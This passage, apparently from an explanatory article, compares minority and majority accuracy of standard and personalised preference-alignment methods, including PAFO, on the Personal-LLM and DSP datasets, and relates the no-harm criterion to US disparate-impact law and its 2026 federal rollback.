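| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
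| Standard, not personalised | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| Personalised (P-RLHF) | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| More weight on the minority | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

On DSP, the standard model predicted the minority's preferences correctly less than a third of the time, which is worse than chance. This suggests that it applied the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite. Personalisation corrected most of the problem and lowered the majority's accuracy by only 0.36 points. This fits the result about inputs that reveal a person's group, because a user's history is evidence of what that user wants.

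Zhao and colleagues define a Pareto improvement relative to a baseline. Their method achieves one over the personalised model, since all four figures rise. Compared with the standard model, the DSP majority loses 0.04 points, so the no-harm condition, read strictly, would rule out the change even though the minority gains 43 points. A loss that small could easily be due to chance.

The results also cover only two groups per dataset. The DSP majority combines two types of user, who make up 60 and 25 per cent of the total, and one type could have lost accuracy while the other gained. The method also does not guarantee that every group avoids a loss. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a certain error term is small, their training steps are close to a direction that helps every group, but they do not prove that the term stays small.

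### What US law compares

US discrimination law has long included a test that compares groups with each other rather than with their own past. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, which JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces to a 1971 Supreme Court decision, an employer can be liable for a neutral policy that produces unequal outcomes, whatever its intent. Under a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of such an impact. If a new model raised selection rates from 40 to 50 per cent in one group and from 20 to 25 per cent in another, both groups would gain, but the second group's rate would still be half the first's. The federal government is now abandoning the doctrine. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact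 provisions for employment are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission will no longer bring such cases. By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The June opinion did not change the statute, however, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law.
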